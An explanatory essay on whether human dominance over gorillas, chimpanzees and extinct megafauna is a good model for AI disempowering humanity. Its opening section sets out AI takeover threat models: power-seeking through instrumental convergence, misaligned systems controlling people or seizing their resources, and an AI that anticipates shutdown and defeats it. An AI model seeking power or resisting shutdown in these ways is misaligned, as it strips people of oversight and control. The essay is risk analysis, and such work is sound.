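# Human Dominance over Other Species as a Model for AI Disempowering Humans

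## The argument from gorillas and chimpanzees to AI

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humanity's future to the current situation of gorillas and chimpanzees. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet wild gorillas live only where humans leave them forest. Few humans wish them harm, but whether any remain in a century depends mostly on what humans do. If the apes came to depend on humans because humans are more capable, humans might come to depend in the same way on machines more capable than themselves.

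The argument is about disempowerment, which means losing the ability to influence one's own future. Disempowerment need not involve death or suffering, since a species can survive, even comfortably, while others make the decisions its survival depends on.

### The comparison from 2014 to 2026

In the preface to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The fate of humans, he wrote, would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses people in general intelligence. In a talk the next year, Bostrom addressed the objection that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He replied that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligent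 machine could too.

The best-known name for the argument, "the gorilla problem", comes from computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem is whether humans can keep control in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell emphasizes that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, who now determine what future gorillas have.

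Richard Ngo (2020) called his version the second species argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people or better.) The argument is that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AI systems will eventually be better than humans at the kinds of task that keep humans in control. If those systems don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defended a hedged form of the argument. He claimed that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals that conflict with human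 ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith wrote that chimpanzees, given the choice, should be careful about building humans, and that humans should likewise be careful about building agents more intelligent than they are. But he called this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" and rested his own case on six separate premises about incentives, technical difficulty and the failure of correction. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In a January 2024 essay, *Gentleness and the Artificial Other*, he reduced the argument to one premise, that advanced AI would resemble a second and more powerful species on Earth, and the conclusion that this is scary. He again conceded that the logic has gaps.

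Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, has recently brought the ape comparison to its widest audience. In an interview with *The Economist*, which Cockatoo transcribed, Musk thought it unlikely that humans would be in control in ten years, saying "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". Musk then went further with the biographer Walter Isaacson, whose new podcast Allen (2026) previewed in October in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, Musk argued that people would find it as hard to make a vastly smarter AI obey as chimpanzees would to give humans orders. But such an AI might not want to rule anybody, since humans don't generally go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. On another podcast in December, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”*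 (2026), Musk suggested that humans may end up as a "chimpanzee tribe" and still be civilisation's most dependable safety net, because people have already proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not.

In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk gave a harsher picture, saying that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed them all into a very small habitat. The trouble with the gentler picture is that both can be true, since humans can leave chimpanzees alone in the forest and still decide how much forest there is.

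### From capability to power

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans decide what becomes of other species.
2. They can do so because of their capabilities.
3. AI will exceed humans in those capabilities.
4. So AI will decide what becomes of humans.

Capability here means the ability to get things done, including planning, learning, cooperating and using technology, so it is broader than one individual's intelligence. Power means the ability to bring about outcomes, including outcomes that others oppose. The short versions of the argument combine two inferences, from capability to power and from power to disempowerment, and each needs its own support.

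The evidence for the move from capability to power is the human record. Carlsmith points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine as things no other species could make. He traces them to a loose cluster of abilities (planning, learning, communicating, imagining, cooperating) that people use together with the culture and technology they inherit. He then gives reasons to think that machines could outdo people at these abilities. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock can tick about ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels about a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons remove one reason for thinking that human ability is near a natural limit, though they don't show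 that a machine will plan or cooperate better than people do.

The premise about AI has to concern the same capabilities that gave humans their power, which is hard to check without knowing what those capabilities were. Greater intelligence alone can't be enough, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and never ruled them.

*The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Mike Brock, September 2026) focuses on this gap. It starts with a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom attributed human power over animals to intelligence and added that machines exceeding human intelligence "could be very powerful relative to us". Brock objects that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness but doesn't establish which capacities would put a machine in the position humans now hold. Anyone arguing for that conclusion has to identify what the machine can do and then explain how that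 would give it power over people who may resist. In the podcast discussion that prompted the essay, guests moved from a machine that is better at a task to one that is smarter in general, and then to one that pursues a future of its own choosing, as if these were one claim. Brock also points out that researchers who define intelligence don't agree on what it is. François Chollet measures it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom's working definition is roughly skill at finding means to an end.

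Brock's objection seems right against the podcast version of the argument, but it is weaker against the longer versions. Ngo writes specifically about the tasks by which humans maintain their control, and Carlsmith names them: scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. One can test a machine on these tasks. Brock also asks how accomplishments become power over people who object. That is harder to answer, and the comparison with gorillas doesn't help much. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) lists three claims that would provide an answer: that some goal-driven AI systems will be substantially more capable than humans at the relevant tasks, that such systems will outnumber humans, and that humans will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. The comparison with apes has no bearing on the last claim,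 because gorillas never handed power to humans.

Brock also points out that a goal in the engineer's sense is different from the experience of wanting something, and that a machine can resist interruption without fearing death. This is true, but the argument doesn't require AI to have experiences. Carlsmith defines an agent roughly as anything that pursues objectives guided by a model of the world, and such a system could take control of a power grid whether or not it feels anything.

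### From power to disempowerment

Machines could become far more powerful than people without people losing anything, as Bales shows by separating two ordinary senses of "power". Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients. Bales judges a quick argument for AI disempowering humans invalid because it starts from the claim that AI systems will gain power-to and concludes as if they had gained power-over.

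The usual way to repair the argument begins with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference. Bales gives the example of money, which helps with almost any goal. More of it usually helps more, so many goal-driven systems might try to get it and might not stop at a modest amount. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call the resulting worry the Problem of Power-Seeking. According to Carlsmith, this problem differs from other technological accidents because the system would actively oppose efforts to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive, even when, like contamination, it is hard to clean up.

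Instrumental convergence leaves open what AI systems would use power for, so an argument that they will disempower humans also needs a premise about misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not want it to have. A powerful system whose goals included human freedom and welfare would have reasons to hold back, even if money and computers were useful to it. Ngo therefore makes misalignment a separate premise. So does Leonard Dung in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which holds that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of *misaligned* goals, so an AI with such goals will try it. Dung's earlier premises, that AI capable of disempowering humanity is practically possible by 2100 and that competition will get it built, would not establish the conclusion on their own. The four-line argument about gorillas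 has no premise about misalignment, so it supports the conclusion that AI would decide what happens to humans but not any conclusion about what AI would decide.

Bales identifies two ways that AI systems with misaligned goals could disempower humans. In one, the systems seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This works only within a range of capability that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control anyone, and a sufficiently strong one gains little from human labour and has little to fear from human anger. It also works most straightforwardly if AI systems gain more from force than from trade. Nations often don't, since even the winner of a war suffers losses. People under attack could also retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

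AI systems could also disempower people without giving anyone orders, by taking land, energy, factories or money that people need and using it for their own purposes. The risk depends heavily on the scope of the systems' goals. A trading program that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might have a use for a whole continent's resources, while one that must advise on a single stock within the next minute would not.

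Gorillas fit the route through resources far better than the route through control. They do almost no work for humans and hardly threaten them, so humans have had little reason to command them. Humans mostly want the land. Bostrom's story of chimpanzees at the off switch fits the route through control, because its point is that the more capable side anticipates opposition and defeats it. Both stories end badly for the apes, but finding one convincing doesn't automatically give a reader reason to accept the other.

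Bales thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are radically more capable than humans and have goals of unbounded scope, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### What humans meant, and what gorillas lost

People who speak of humans "dominating" other species often blur three different states of mind. A hunter who shoots a gorilla intends to kill that gorilla. A government that tries to clear a region of a pest intends to subdue or remove a whole population. A farmer who fells trees to plant crops intends neither, and may never have seen an ape. The farmer's effect on gorillas is side-effect harm, meaning unintended harm that results from pursuing another goal.

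A thousand hunters may each intend to kill one animal without any of them intending the decline of the species, so the decline can be a side effect of deliberate killings. Evidence that humans killed members of a species is therefore weak evidence that they wanted to rule it or be rid of it. Similarly, an AI system could take many hostile actions against particular people without any plan against humanity, or many systems with modest aims might together cause an outcome that none of them intended. Bales mentions the second possibility, comparing it to locusts stripping an area of vegetation, but sets it aside as needing a separate paper.

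It is also unclear whether gorillas lost control of their future or never had it. Gorillas never planned their long-term future together, and before humans were numerous, climate, disease, food and predators determined how many gorillas there were and where they lived. If disempowerment strictly means losing influence over one's future, one might reply that gorillas had no such influence to lose, and that humans merely replaced natural forces such as drought in determining what happened to them.

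Bales doesn't discuss gorillas, but he divides human disempowerment into three forms that are useful for thinking about them. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of whatever influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilisation. Gorillas can't have suffered that, since they had no civilisation to shape. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. Gorillas can suffer that, because an animal whose forest is gone can no longer feed itself or keep its group together. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power, and on one view the power doesn't have to be used. It is debatable whether power between species can be called illegitimate, but gorillas do depend on humans, who can now decide the fate of a gorilla population, as nobody could a few thousand years ago.

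So gorillas lost capacities and independence, but not collective control over their future, which they never had. Humans have more to lose, because they do make collective decisions about their future, however badly. Bales imagines a case in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and lives well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Gorillas in an equivalent position would have lost nothing, but humans would have lost their say in most of what happens. Bales leaves it partly open whether that counts as disempowerment. Humans also start with advantages that gorillas lacked, since they now control the laws, weapons and power stations and know about the danger in advance. An argument that humans will end up like gorillas therefore has to explain how humans would lose this control, and the gorilla case can't show that because gorillas never had it.

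### What an analogy can prove

The comparison with gorillas can refute general claims, such as the claim that a more capable party is dangerous only when it is hostile. Gorillas seem to be a counterexample, since humans have endangered them largely without hostility. The comparison can also suggest mechanisms to look for, such as competition for land. It can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to disempower humans, because the rise of humans is a single event that took place under particular circumstances, among apes on savannahs over several million years.

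Carlsmith considers the argument less than airtight for several reasons. Human control over other species has limits, and it is debatable whether intelligence, even combined with accumulated culture and technology, best explains that control. He gives more weight to the fact that humans will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He still thinks some of the worry remains, because human abilities have been an unprecedented force on the planet, and releasing much more of that force in a non-human form would be reason for caution even without the comparison to apes.

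In his January 2024 essay *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies*, Matthew Barnett objected more generally that writers on AI risk rely on analogies where they should give arguments, and that they select the analogies that suit them. For example, someone who expects AI to be obedient can counter the gorilla analogy with sheepdogs, which live among more capable beings and do rather well. Neither analogy settles anything until someone shows that AI resembles the animal in the respects that matter.

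Ngo had already answered this sort of complaint in 2020. He repeatedly compares the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence. He admits that the two are not fully analogous, but defends the comparison because humans are the best available example of a generally intelligent agent. That is a good reason to study the human case, but not to study only humans' relationship with gorillas, because humans have also lived alongside rats, horses, whales and dogs, with very different results. If the problem is selective choice of animals, the solution is to examine many species, including those that don't fit the argument, and ask the same questions about each.

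The stronger party is the side that can better shape the world against the other's wishes, and the other side is the weaker party. What gave the stronger party its advantage? It may have been numbers, weapons or disease rather than cleverness, so the answer tests the inference from capability to power. Did the stronger party intend to kill individuals, to subdue a species, or neither? What did the weaker party lose? If it kept something, was that because of its own abilities, its usefulness, the stronger party's restraint, or only because it lived somewhere nobody else wanted?

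## Gorillas and chimpanzees in Central Africa: a decline that nobody planned

Close to 99% of the world's gorillas are western lowland gorillas, which live in the forests of Gabon, Cameroon, the Republic of Congo and three neighbouring countries. Central chimpanzees live in almost the same forests, among the same people. Field teams there have counted both apes and recorded what people do to them, so if humans have endangered the apes without wishing them harm, there should be evidence of it in this region.

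### Counting apes by their nests

*Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) provides the best figures. It combines surveys of 59 sites in five countries, which took field teams 61,000 person-days between 2003 and 2013. Observers rarely see apes in dense forest, so they count nests. Every weaned ape builds a nest to sleep in each night, and a gorilla's nest lasts about 108 days on average, so 108 nests in a patch of forest imply roughly one gorilla. The teams walked 8,700 km and recorded more than 20,000 nests. Strindberg and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that related nest density to features of each place, such as tree height, distance to the nearest road and the presence of guards. They used the model to estimate how many apes lived in unsurveyed forest.

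They put the number of western lowland gorillas at 449,300 in 2005 (95% confidence interval 424,244 to 595,564) and 361,919 in 2013 (302,973 to 460,093). The two intervals overlap slightly, but both totals come from one model, so a mistake about how long nests last, for example, would push both in the same direction and barely change the percentage loss. For central chimpanzees the estimate is 128,760 (114,208 to 317,039), with no statistically significant change over the period. That estimate is so uncertain that a real decline could easily go undetected, and Strindberg and colleagues think it unlikely that chimpanzee numbers held steady.

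The gorilla figures fell by 19.4% in eight years, from 449,300 to 361,919. If the population lost the same fraction *r* every year, then (1 − *r*)⁸ = 361,919 ÷ 449,300 ≈ 0.806, which makes *r* about 2.7%. At that rate, the population would halve in ln 2 ÷ 0.027, or about 26 years, though eight years of data can't guarantee that the rate will hold that long.

The decline had begun well before 2005. Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues (2018) report in *Gorilla gorilla (amended version of 2016 assessment)* that Gabon lost half its gorillas between 1983 and 2000. Earlier estimates of the whole subspecies were lower, at 150,000 to 250,000, because they left out gorillas in areas that nobody had surveyed, as three of the researchers explain in Gorilla Journal's *New Population Estimate for Western Lowland Gorillas*. The higher recent estimate therefore doesn't mean that gorillas have recovered.

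Nobody seems to have repeated the count across the whole range since 2013. Extrapolating the loss of 2.7% a year gives about 255,000 gorillas in 2026. Newer local counts are more encouraging. Mongabay's *Elephants, gorillas and chimps hold out in Cameroon's largest protected landscape* (2025) describes a survey of two national parks and the surrounding forest that found about 19,500 great apes, roughly as many as in 2016. Gorillas had increased slightly in both parks, and chimpanzees had tripled in one. Hunting pressure had also increased across much of the study area.

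*Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai* (Robbins, Manguette and colleagues, 2022) followed the gorillas that visit a swampy clearing in a Congolese national park. Their number rose from 101 to 226 in 25 years, mostly because gorillas moved in. Without these arrivals, the population grew by 0.7% a year, and the confidence limits (−0.7% to 2.6%) include no growth. Both studies centre on national parks, so they show that the decline is uneven but not whether it has slowed across the region.

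### From a logging road to a meat market

Hunting is the most widespread threat to gorillas, according to reports from 69 sites between 2015 and 2025 summarised in Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorilla Journal* (2026). Logging, agriculture and mining were the next most often reported. A count of sites doesn't measure how many gorillas each threat kills, and the threats are hard to separate because logging makes hunting easier.

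Logging companies have to build roads to reach timber in remote forest. The roads make it easier for hunters to get in and bring meat out, and the companies' workers add to the demand for food. In unguarded forest, Strindberg and colleagues' model predicts 55% more gorilla nests 25 km from a road than half a kilometre from one. They attribute this to the extra time and effort hunters need to walk farther from the road.

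Most of these hunters are poor, and they hunt for income as well as food. Abernethy, Coad and colleagues report in *Extent and ecological consequences of hunting in Central African rainforests* (2013) that over nine in ten village hunters sell some of what they kill. Many of the buyers live in cities, and they often prefer wild meat and pay extra for it even when they could get cheaper protein. The share of the region's people living in cities has grown from about 20% in 1960 to about 60%, so demand has grown far from the forest. Penalties are unlikely, so wildlife is an easy source of income for a village with little else to sell.

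Equatorial Guinea now has 2,900 km of roads in 28,000 square km, so traders can bring bushmeat to market fresh, whereas elsewhere they usually have to smoke it for the journey. Researchers who surveyed the country's markets and roadsides in 2025 found threatened species openly on sale, often in front of officials, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe. Sellers also offered the skulls and hands of gorillas and chimpanzees for medicine or ritual.

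Gorillas suffer more from hunting than chimpanzees do, partly because of how they live. They travel on the ground in stable groups of about ten, led by one adult male, and leave trails that a hunter can follow. The male defends the group, which brings him within range of a gun. If he dies and the group breaks up, an unrelated male may kill the infants, so one shot can lead to several deaths. Chimpanzees split into small parties that scatter quickly and keep quiet. *Higher convergence of human-great ape enteric eukaryotic viromes in central African forest* reports that hunters interviewed in southeastern Cameroon said gorillas are easier to find and kill than chimpanzees.

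Ebola has killed apes faster than hunters usually do. *Recovery Potential of a Western Lowland Gorilla Population* (Genton, Cristescu and colleagues, 2012) reports that researchers had identified 377 gorillas at the Lokoué clearing in Congo before the virus arrived in 2004. They could find 38 two years after the outbreak and 40 after six years. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* (Ryan and Walsh, 2011) lists Ebola death rates of 91% and 96% for gorillas in two outbreaks at Lossi, also in Congo, and 77% for chimpanzees there.

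But new Ebola outbreaks probably don't explain much of the loss between 2005 and 2013. When Strindberg and colleagues published their results, nobody had detected Ebola in the region's apes since 2005. The disease's main effect in those years may have been on how populations recovered from earlier outbreaks. Where patrols kept poachers out, some ape populations began to grow again 10 to 20 years after an outbreak. Even without poaching, a full recovery could take 75 to 131 years, and where hunting continues it may never happen.

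Forest loss has so far played a smaller part in the decline than the familiar picture of farmers displacing apes suggests. Loggers in this region usually cut only selected trees. Gorillas tolerate this fairly well because herbs they like to eat grow in the gaps. Chimpanzees depend more on fruit trees, and they were much scarcer in logged forest than in unlogged forest even where nobody hunted. Companies often return to log the same forest every 30 or 40 years, which doesn't give the trees apes depend on enough time to grow back. Oil palm plantations are far worse for apes because planters have to clear all the trees. By 2018, governments had allocated less than 1% of the apes' range to oil palm, though that share could grow quickly if the crop became more profitable there.

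In these forests, humans have mostly taken gorillas' bodies rather than their land. The stronger party is still using resources for its own purposes, but those resources include the gorillas themselves.

### What the people involved intended

Shooting a gorilla is illegal everywhere gorillas live, because national laws and international conventions forbid killing, capturing or trading great apes. A hunter has to kill the gorilla to get its meat, so the death is intended and not a side effect. The phrase "without any intent to harm" is therefore false of hunting, the most widespread cause of the decline.

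Nobody in this trade is trying to make the species decline, though. A hunter who sells gorilla meat gains nothing if gorillas disappear, and would probably prefer the forest to be full of them. Hunters also don't seem to feel much hostility toward the animals. One told the interviewers in Cameroon, "You need a strong heart to kill a chimpanzee." In *Using physical contact heterogeneity and frequency to characterize dynamics of human exposure*, another described finding a chimpanzee in a trap, where it raised its hands as if pleading. He took no pleasure in killing it. Such a death is only partly accidental. A trap catches whatever steps into it, but the hunter then has to decide what to do.

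Logging companies are less directly involved in the killing, but they still bear some responsibility. They build roads for timber, and any harm to apes is a predictable side effect that they can reduce. Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, studied seven pairs of logging concessions in Gabon and Congo. In each pair, one concession was certified by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose rules require companies to control hunting. Certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other meat and pay rangers. Camera traps in the certified concessions recorded mammals heavier than 100 kg at 2.7 times the rate in the others. The study can't show which measures made the difference, and companies that seek certification may be more careful in other ways. But it does show that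 large animals can survive logging much better than they usually do. A company that knows this and leaves its old roads open has accepted the harm, even if it doesn't intend it.

Governments explicitly protect the apes by law, but they enforce those laws poorly. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's *Regional action plan for the conservation of western lowland gorillas*, which covers 2015 to 2025, blames weak law enforcement and corruption, along with the demand for meat and easier access to the forest.

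People are largely not responsible for Ebola outbreaks among the apes. The virus persists somewhere in the forest, and nobody released it. People bear some responsibility for what happens afterwards, because their hunting can prevent the survivors from recovering, but an account of human dominance shouldn't count the deaths at Lokoué as an example.

It is often said, probably correctly, that few humans wish gorillas harm, but a very small number of people acting badly can cause gorillas to decline. Between 2005 and 2013 the subspecies shrank by about 11,000 animals a year in a region that had about 43 million people by 2018, or about one gorilla a year for every 4,000 people. Gorillas reproduce so slowly that even a small rise in their death rate can make a population shrink. Most people's goodwill does not prevent this unless somebody stops the few who hunt.

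### What guards change

Strindberg and colleagues found that the presence of guards predicted how many gorillas lived in a place better than any other condition they examined, including Ebola, distance to a road and tree height. Gorillas were scarcer near roads where there were no guards, but slightly more common near roads where there were guards, probably because of the herbs that grow where loggers have let in the light.

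On a scale where the model's predicted density of gorilla nests is 100 in guarded Congolese forest half a kilometre from a road, with few people and no history of Ebola, similar forest without guards has a density of 48 if the nearest road is 25 km away and about 31 if a road is close by. Guards therefore matter more than remoteness, and a guarded roadside should have about three times as many gorillas as an unguarded one.

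These are correlations, and guarded forests may hold more gorillas because governments and charities send guards to places that already have many. That explains less well why gorillas avoid roads only where there are no guards, a pattern we would expect if the danger came from hunters using the roads. The comparison of logging concessions also suggests that hunting is the danger, since Zwerts and colleagues also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified ones. Guards seem to save gorillas, though perhaps not as many as the raw comparison suggests.

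Most gorillas have no such protection. Guards cover only about 23% of the two apes' combined range, and almost 59% of western lowland gorillas live outside the areas they patrol. Even inside protected areas, a fifth of the gorillas live in parks without guards. A guarded reserve can also go mostly unpatrolled. In the Itombwe reserve, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 40 staff look after 5,372 square kilometres, or about 134 square kilometres each. In 2025 their patrols reached about a fifth of the reserve and removed 721 traps. Grauer's gorillas, the subspecies that lives there, fell from about 17,000 before the region's civil war to about 6,800. Armed groups control much of the mining there, and although the war was not about gorillas, miners and fighters have brought hunting with them.

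Chimpanzees benefit less than gorillas do from guards, and more from local taboos against eating them. Such a taboo was the best predictor of chimpanzee density among the factors people could influence. Along the Gabonese coast, where people keep the taboo, the predicted density of nests was 88% higher than in a comparable part of Congo with little human activity. Many people who keep it say that chimpanzees look too much like humans, so resembling the more powerful species has helped chimpanzees, but only where people care about the resemblance. Such taboos cover about 5% of the chimpanzees' range in this region and only about 1% of the gorillas'.

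The apes' decline is good evidence that human power has made them dependent on humans. A gorilla can still find food, defend its group and raise its young, but its population's survival increasingly depends on human decisions such as closing a road or paying a ranger. One logging concession in northern Congo holds about a fifth of all western lowland gorillas, so the managers of a single business can affect the future of the subspecies more than any gorilla can. Dependence on humans can also help the apes, as it has helped mountain gorillas, whose numbers in Uganda are still growing, according to preliminary census results in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

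Human power explains why people's decisions matter so much to the apes, but it doesn't determine those decisions. The hunter and the guard may come from the same village and carry similar guns. Which of them prevails depends on wages, prices, courts and local customs, and none of these follow from humans being more capable than gorillas.

Humans' treatment of two closely related species also cannot show how often large differences in power lead to decline. The two apes fared differently among the same people. Someone who studied only the chimpanzees would have found no detectable decline between 2005 and 2013, and might have concluded that living beside a far more capable species was fairly safe.

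## Large mammals that died out after humans arrived

Between about 50,000 and 5,000 years ago, most of the world's largest land animals died out, in many places within a few thousand years of the first people's arrival. The decline of gorillas in Central Africa depends on guns, logging roads and city markets, but these earlier people may have done far more damage with stone tools and no governments. As late as 8000 BCE, near the end of the main wave of extinctions, only about 5 million people lived on Earth.

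Scientists have argued for more than two centuries about whether people caused these extinctions. If people did, a species can destroy others with a far smaller advantage than modern humans have over gorillas.

### What disappeared, and when

Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more survived to 1000 CE, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). The survivors include elephants, rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus and the giraffe. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial died out, as did predators such as sabre-toothed cats. Very few species of small mammal or plant died out. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years fell so heavily on large animals.

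The losses varied greatly by continent. The figures below come from Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) and are for genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than 44 kg.

| Continent | Share of large genera lost | Main extinctions (years ago) | First modern humans (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 88% | 50,000–40,000 | 65,000–44,000 |
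| South America | 83% | 12,000–8,000 | 16,000–8,000 |
| North America | 72% | 13,500–11,500 | 20,000–12,000 |
| Eurasia | 35% | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 | 48,000–40,000 |
| Africa | 21% | at least three genera in the last 11,700 | humans evolved there |

*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) identified 177 mammal species of 10 kg or more that died out worldwide or across a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62 of them and Africa lost 18. What is now Uruguay lost 78% of its large species, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13%.

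People mostly reached islands later than continents, and the islands' large animals mostly died out later too. The extinctions came about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand, where the largest animals lost were flightless birds. On the continents, uncertain arrival dates make it hard to tell how closely the extinctions followed human arrival. People may have reached Australia 20,000 years before most of its large animals disappeared, or only shortly before.

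### How a small excess of deaths ends a species

Large animals generally breed slowly. An elephant, for example, is pregnant for nearly two years and usually has one calf. Koch and Barnosky (2006) note in *Late Quaternary Extinctions* that slow-breeding animals suffered heavily in these extinctions whatever their size. This suggests size mattered partly because large animals tend to breed slowly. Hunting also explains this pattern better than environmental change alone does.

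Very few extra deaths a year can wipe out a slow-breeding species. *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth* draws on computer simulations by the archaeologist Steven Mithen, in which hunters could wipe out a healthy mammoth population by killing just over 2.7% of it a year. For a population in poor condition, 0.35% could be enough. These percentages count only animals that would otherwise have lived until the following year.

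Such a decline can be very slow. Suppose a hypothetical herd of 10,000 animals can grow by at most 3% a year, and hunters kill 4% of it each year. The herd then shrinks by 1% a year, so after *t* years it has 10,000 × 0.99ᵗ animals. Over 30 adult years, a hunter sees it shrink by roughly a quarter, to about 7,400. The herd takes ln 0.001 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 700 years, to shrink by 99.9%, to ten animals.

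Every generation of hunters could miss the decline, because good and bad years could easily hide the loss of a quarter of the herd over three decades, and the hunters' grandchildren would think of the smaller herd as normal. A species that could grow by 20% a year would still increase after losing the same 4% to hunters, so the same hunting can wipe out one species and barely affect another.

The decline is this slow only if hunters take a fixed share of the herd, which is roughly what happens if they kill a constant proportion of the animals they come across. If they instead killed 400 animals every year, however few were left, the herd would be gone in about 47 years, and older people would remember when it was large.

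Hunters are less likely to go hungry and decline along with their prey if they have other things to eat, so the prey has less chance to recover. Using a general model of predators and prey, Yeakel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026) found in *Bioenergetic trophic trade‐offs determine mass‐dependent extinction thresholds across the Cenozoic* that ample alternative food for a predator lowers the maximum size at which its prey can survive. People who could live on deer, fish and plants could keep killing the occasional mammoth until the species died out.

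The best-known attempt to test the hunting explanation against the fossil record is Alroy (2001), *A multispecies overkill simulation of the end-Pleistocene megafaunal mass extinction*. Alroy simulated people spreading through North America among 41 species of large plant-eaters. He cautiously assumed that the human population grew slowly, that people put limited effort into hunting, and that they killed animals at random rather than seeking out particular species. He took other figures from published research. The simulation did not include climate change or indirect effects such as changes in vegetation.

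Alroy's simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species would survive. If the 41 were typical of a continent that lost 72% of its large genera, that is only slightly better than predicting that all of them would die out, which would have been right about 30 times. But the simulation also came close to the observed figures for human population density, how much game people ate, and how long people and the extinct species lived alongside each other. The results held when Alroy varied the assumptions that existing evidence couldn't settle.

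The extinctions took about 1,000 years, which Alroy said was too slow for the hunters to realise what they were doing until it was too late (Gallessich, *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America*, university press release, 2001). That is a reasonable inference from the timescale, though a simulation of populations can't show what anyone noticed. According to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*, Alroy also argued that the extinctions were unavoidable, but the simulation supports a weaker claim, that modest hunting would have been enough to cause them.

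### Hunters or climate

The last ice age ended during the same period, and humans may have arrived when the large changes in climate were already harming large animals. One can therefore doubt that hunting caused the extinctions without assuming that hunters were too weak to cause them.

The strongest evidence for a human cause is the worldwide pattern of extinctions. Sandom and colleagues divided the world's mainland into 229 regions and compared the share of large mammal species each had lost with its climate and human history. They sorted the regions into three groups: sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved; parts of Eurasia that earlier humans such as Neanderthals had reached or lived close to; and places, mainly Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. This grouping alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses, compared with 20%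 for the best combination of climate measures. Larger temperature changes were associated with larger losses only in Eurasia.

The 229 regions provide fewer than 229 independent tests, because the three groups form huge blocks of land. Any other difference between those blocks could produce a similar pattern. However, the link to human history remained after a statistical correction for similarity between neighbouring regions.

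Svenning and colleagues point out that large animals survived several earlier ice ages that were at least as severe as the last one and had similarly abrupt changes. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before disappearing from both. Researchers can also estimate when large plant-eaters became scarce by studying spores of fungi that grow on dung. In parts of Australia and North America, these spores declined while the climate was fairly stable.

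Two further studies reach similar conclusions. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (Lemoine, Buitenwerf and Svenning, 2023) reports an "overriding impact of *Homo sapiens*". For *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023), Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues used DNA to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 large species that are still alive. They found that 91% had declined, and that declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. This timing fits the spread of people better than it fits changes in climate. But the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning co-wrote all four studies, so they shouldn't count as four independent findings.

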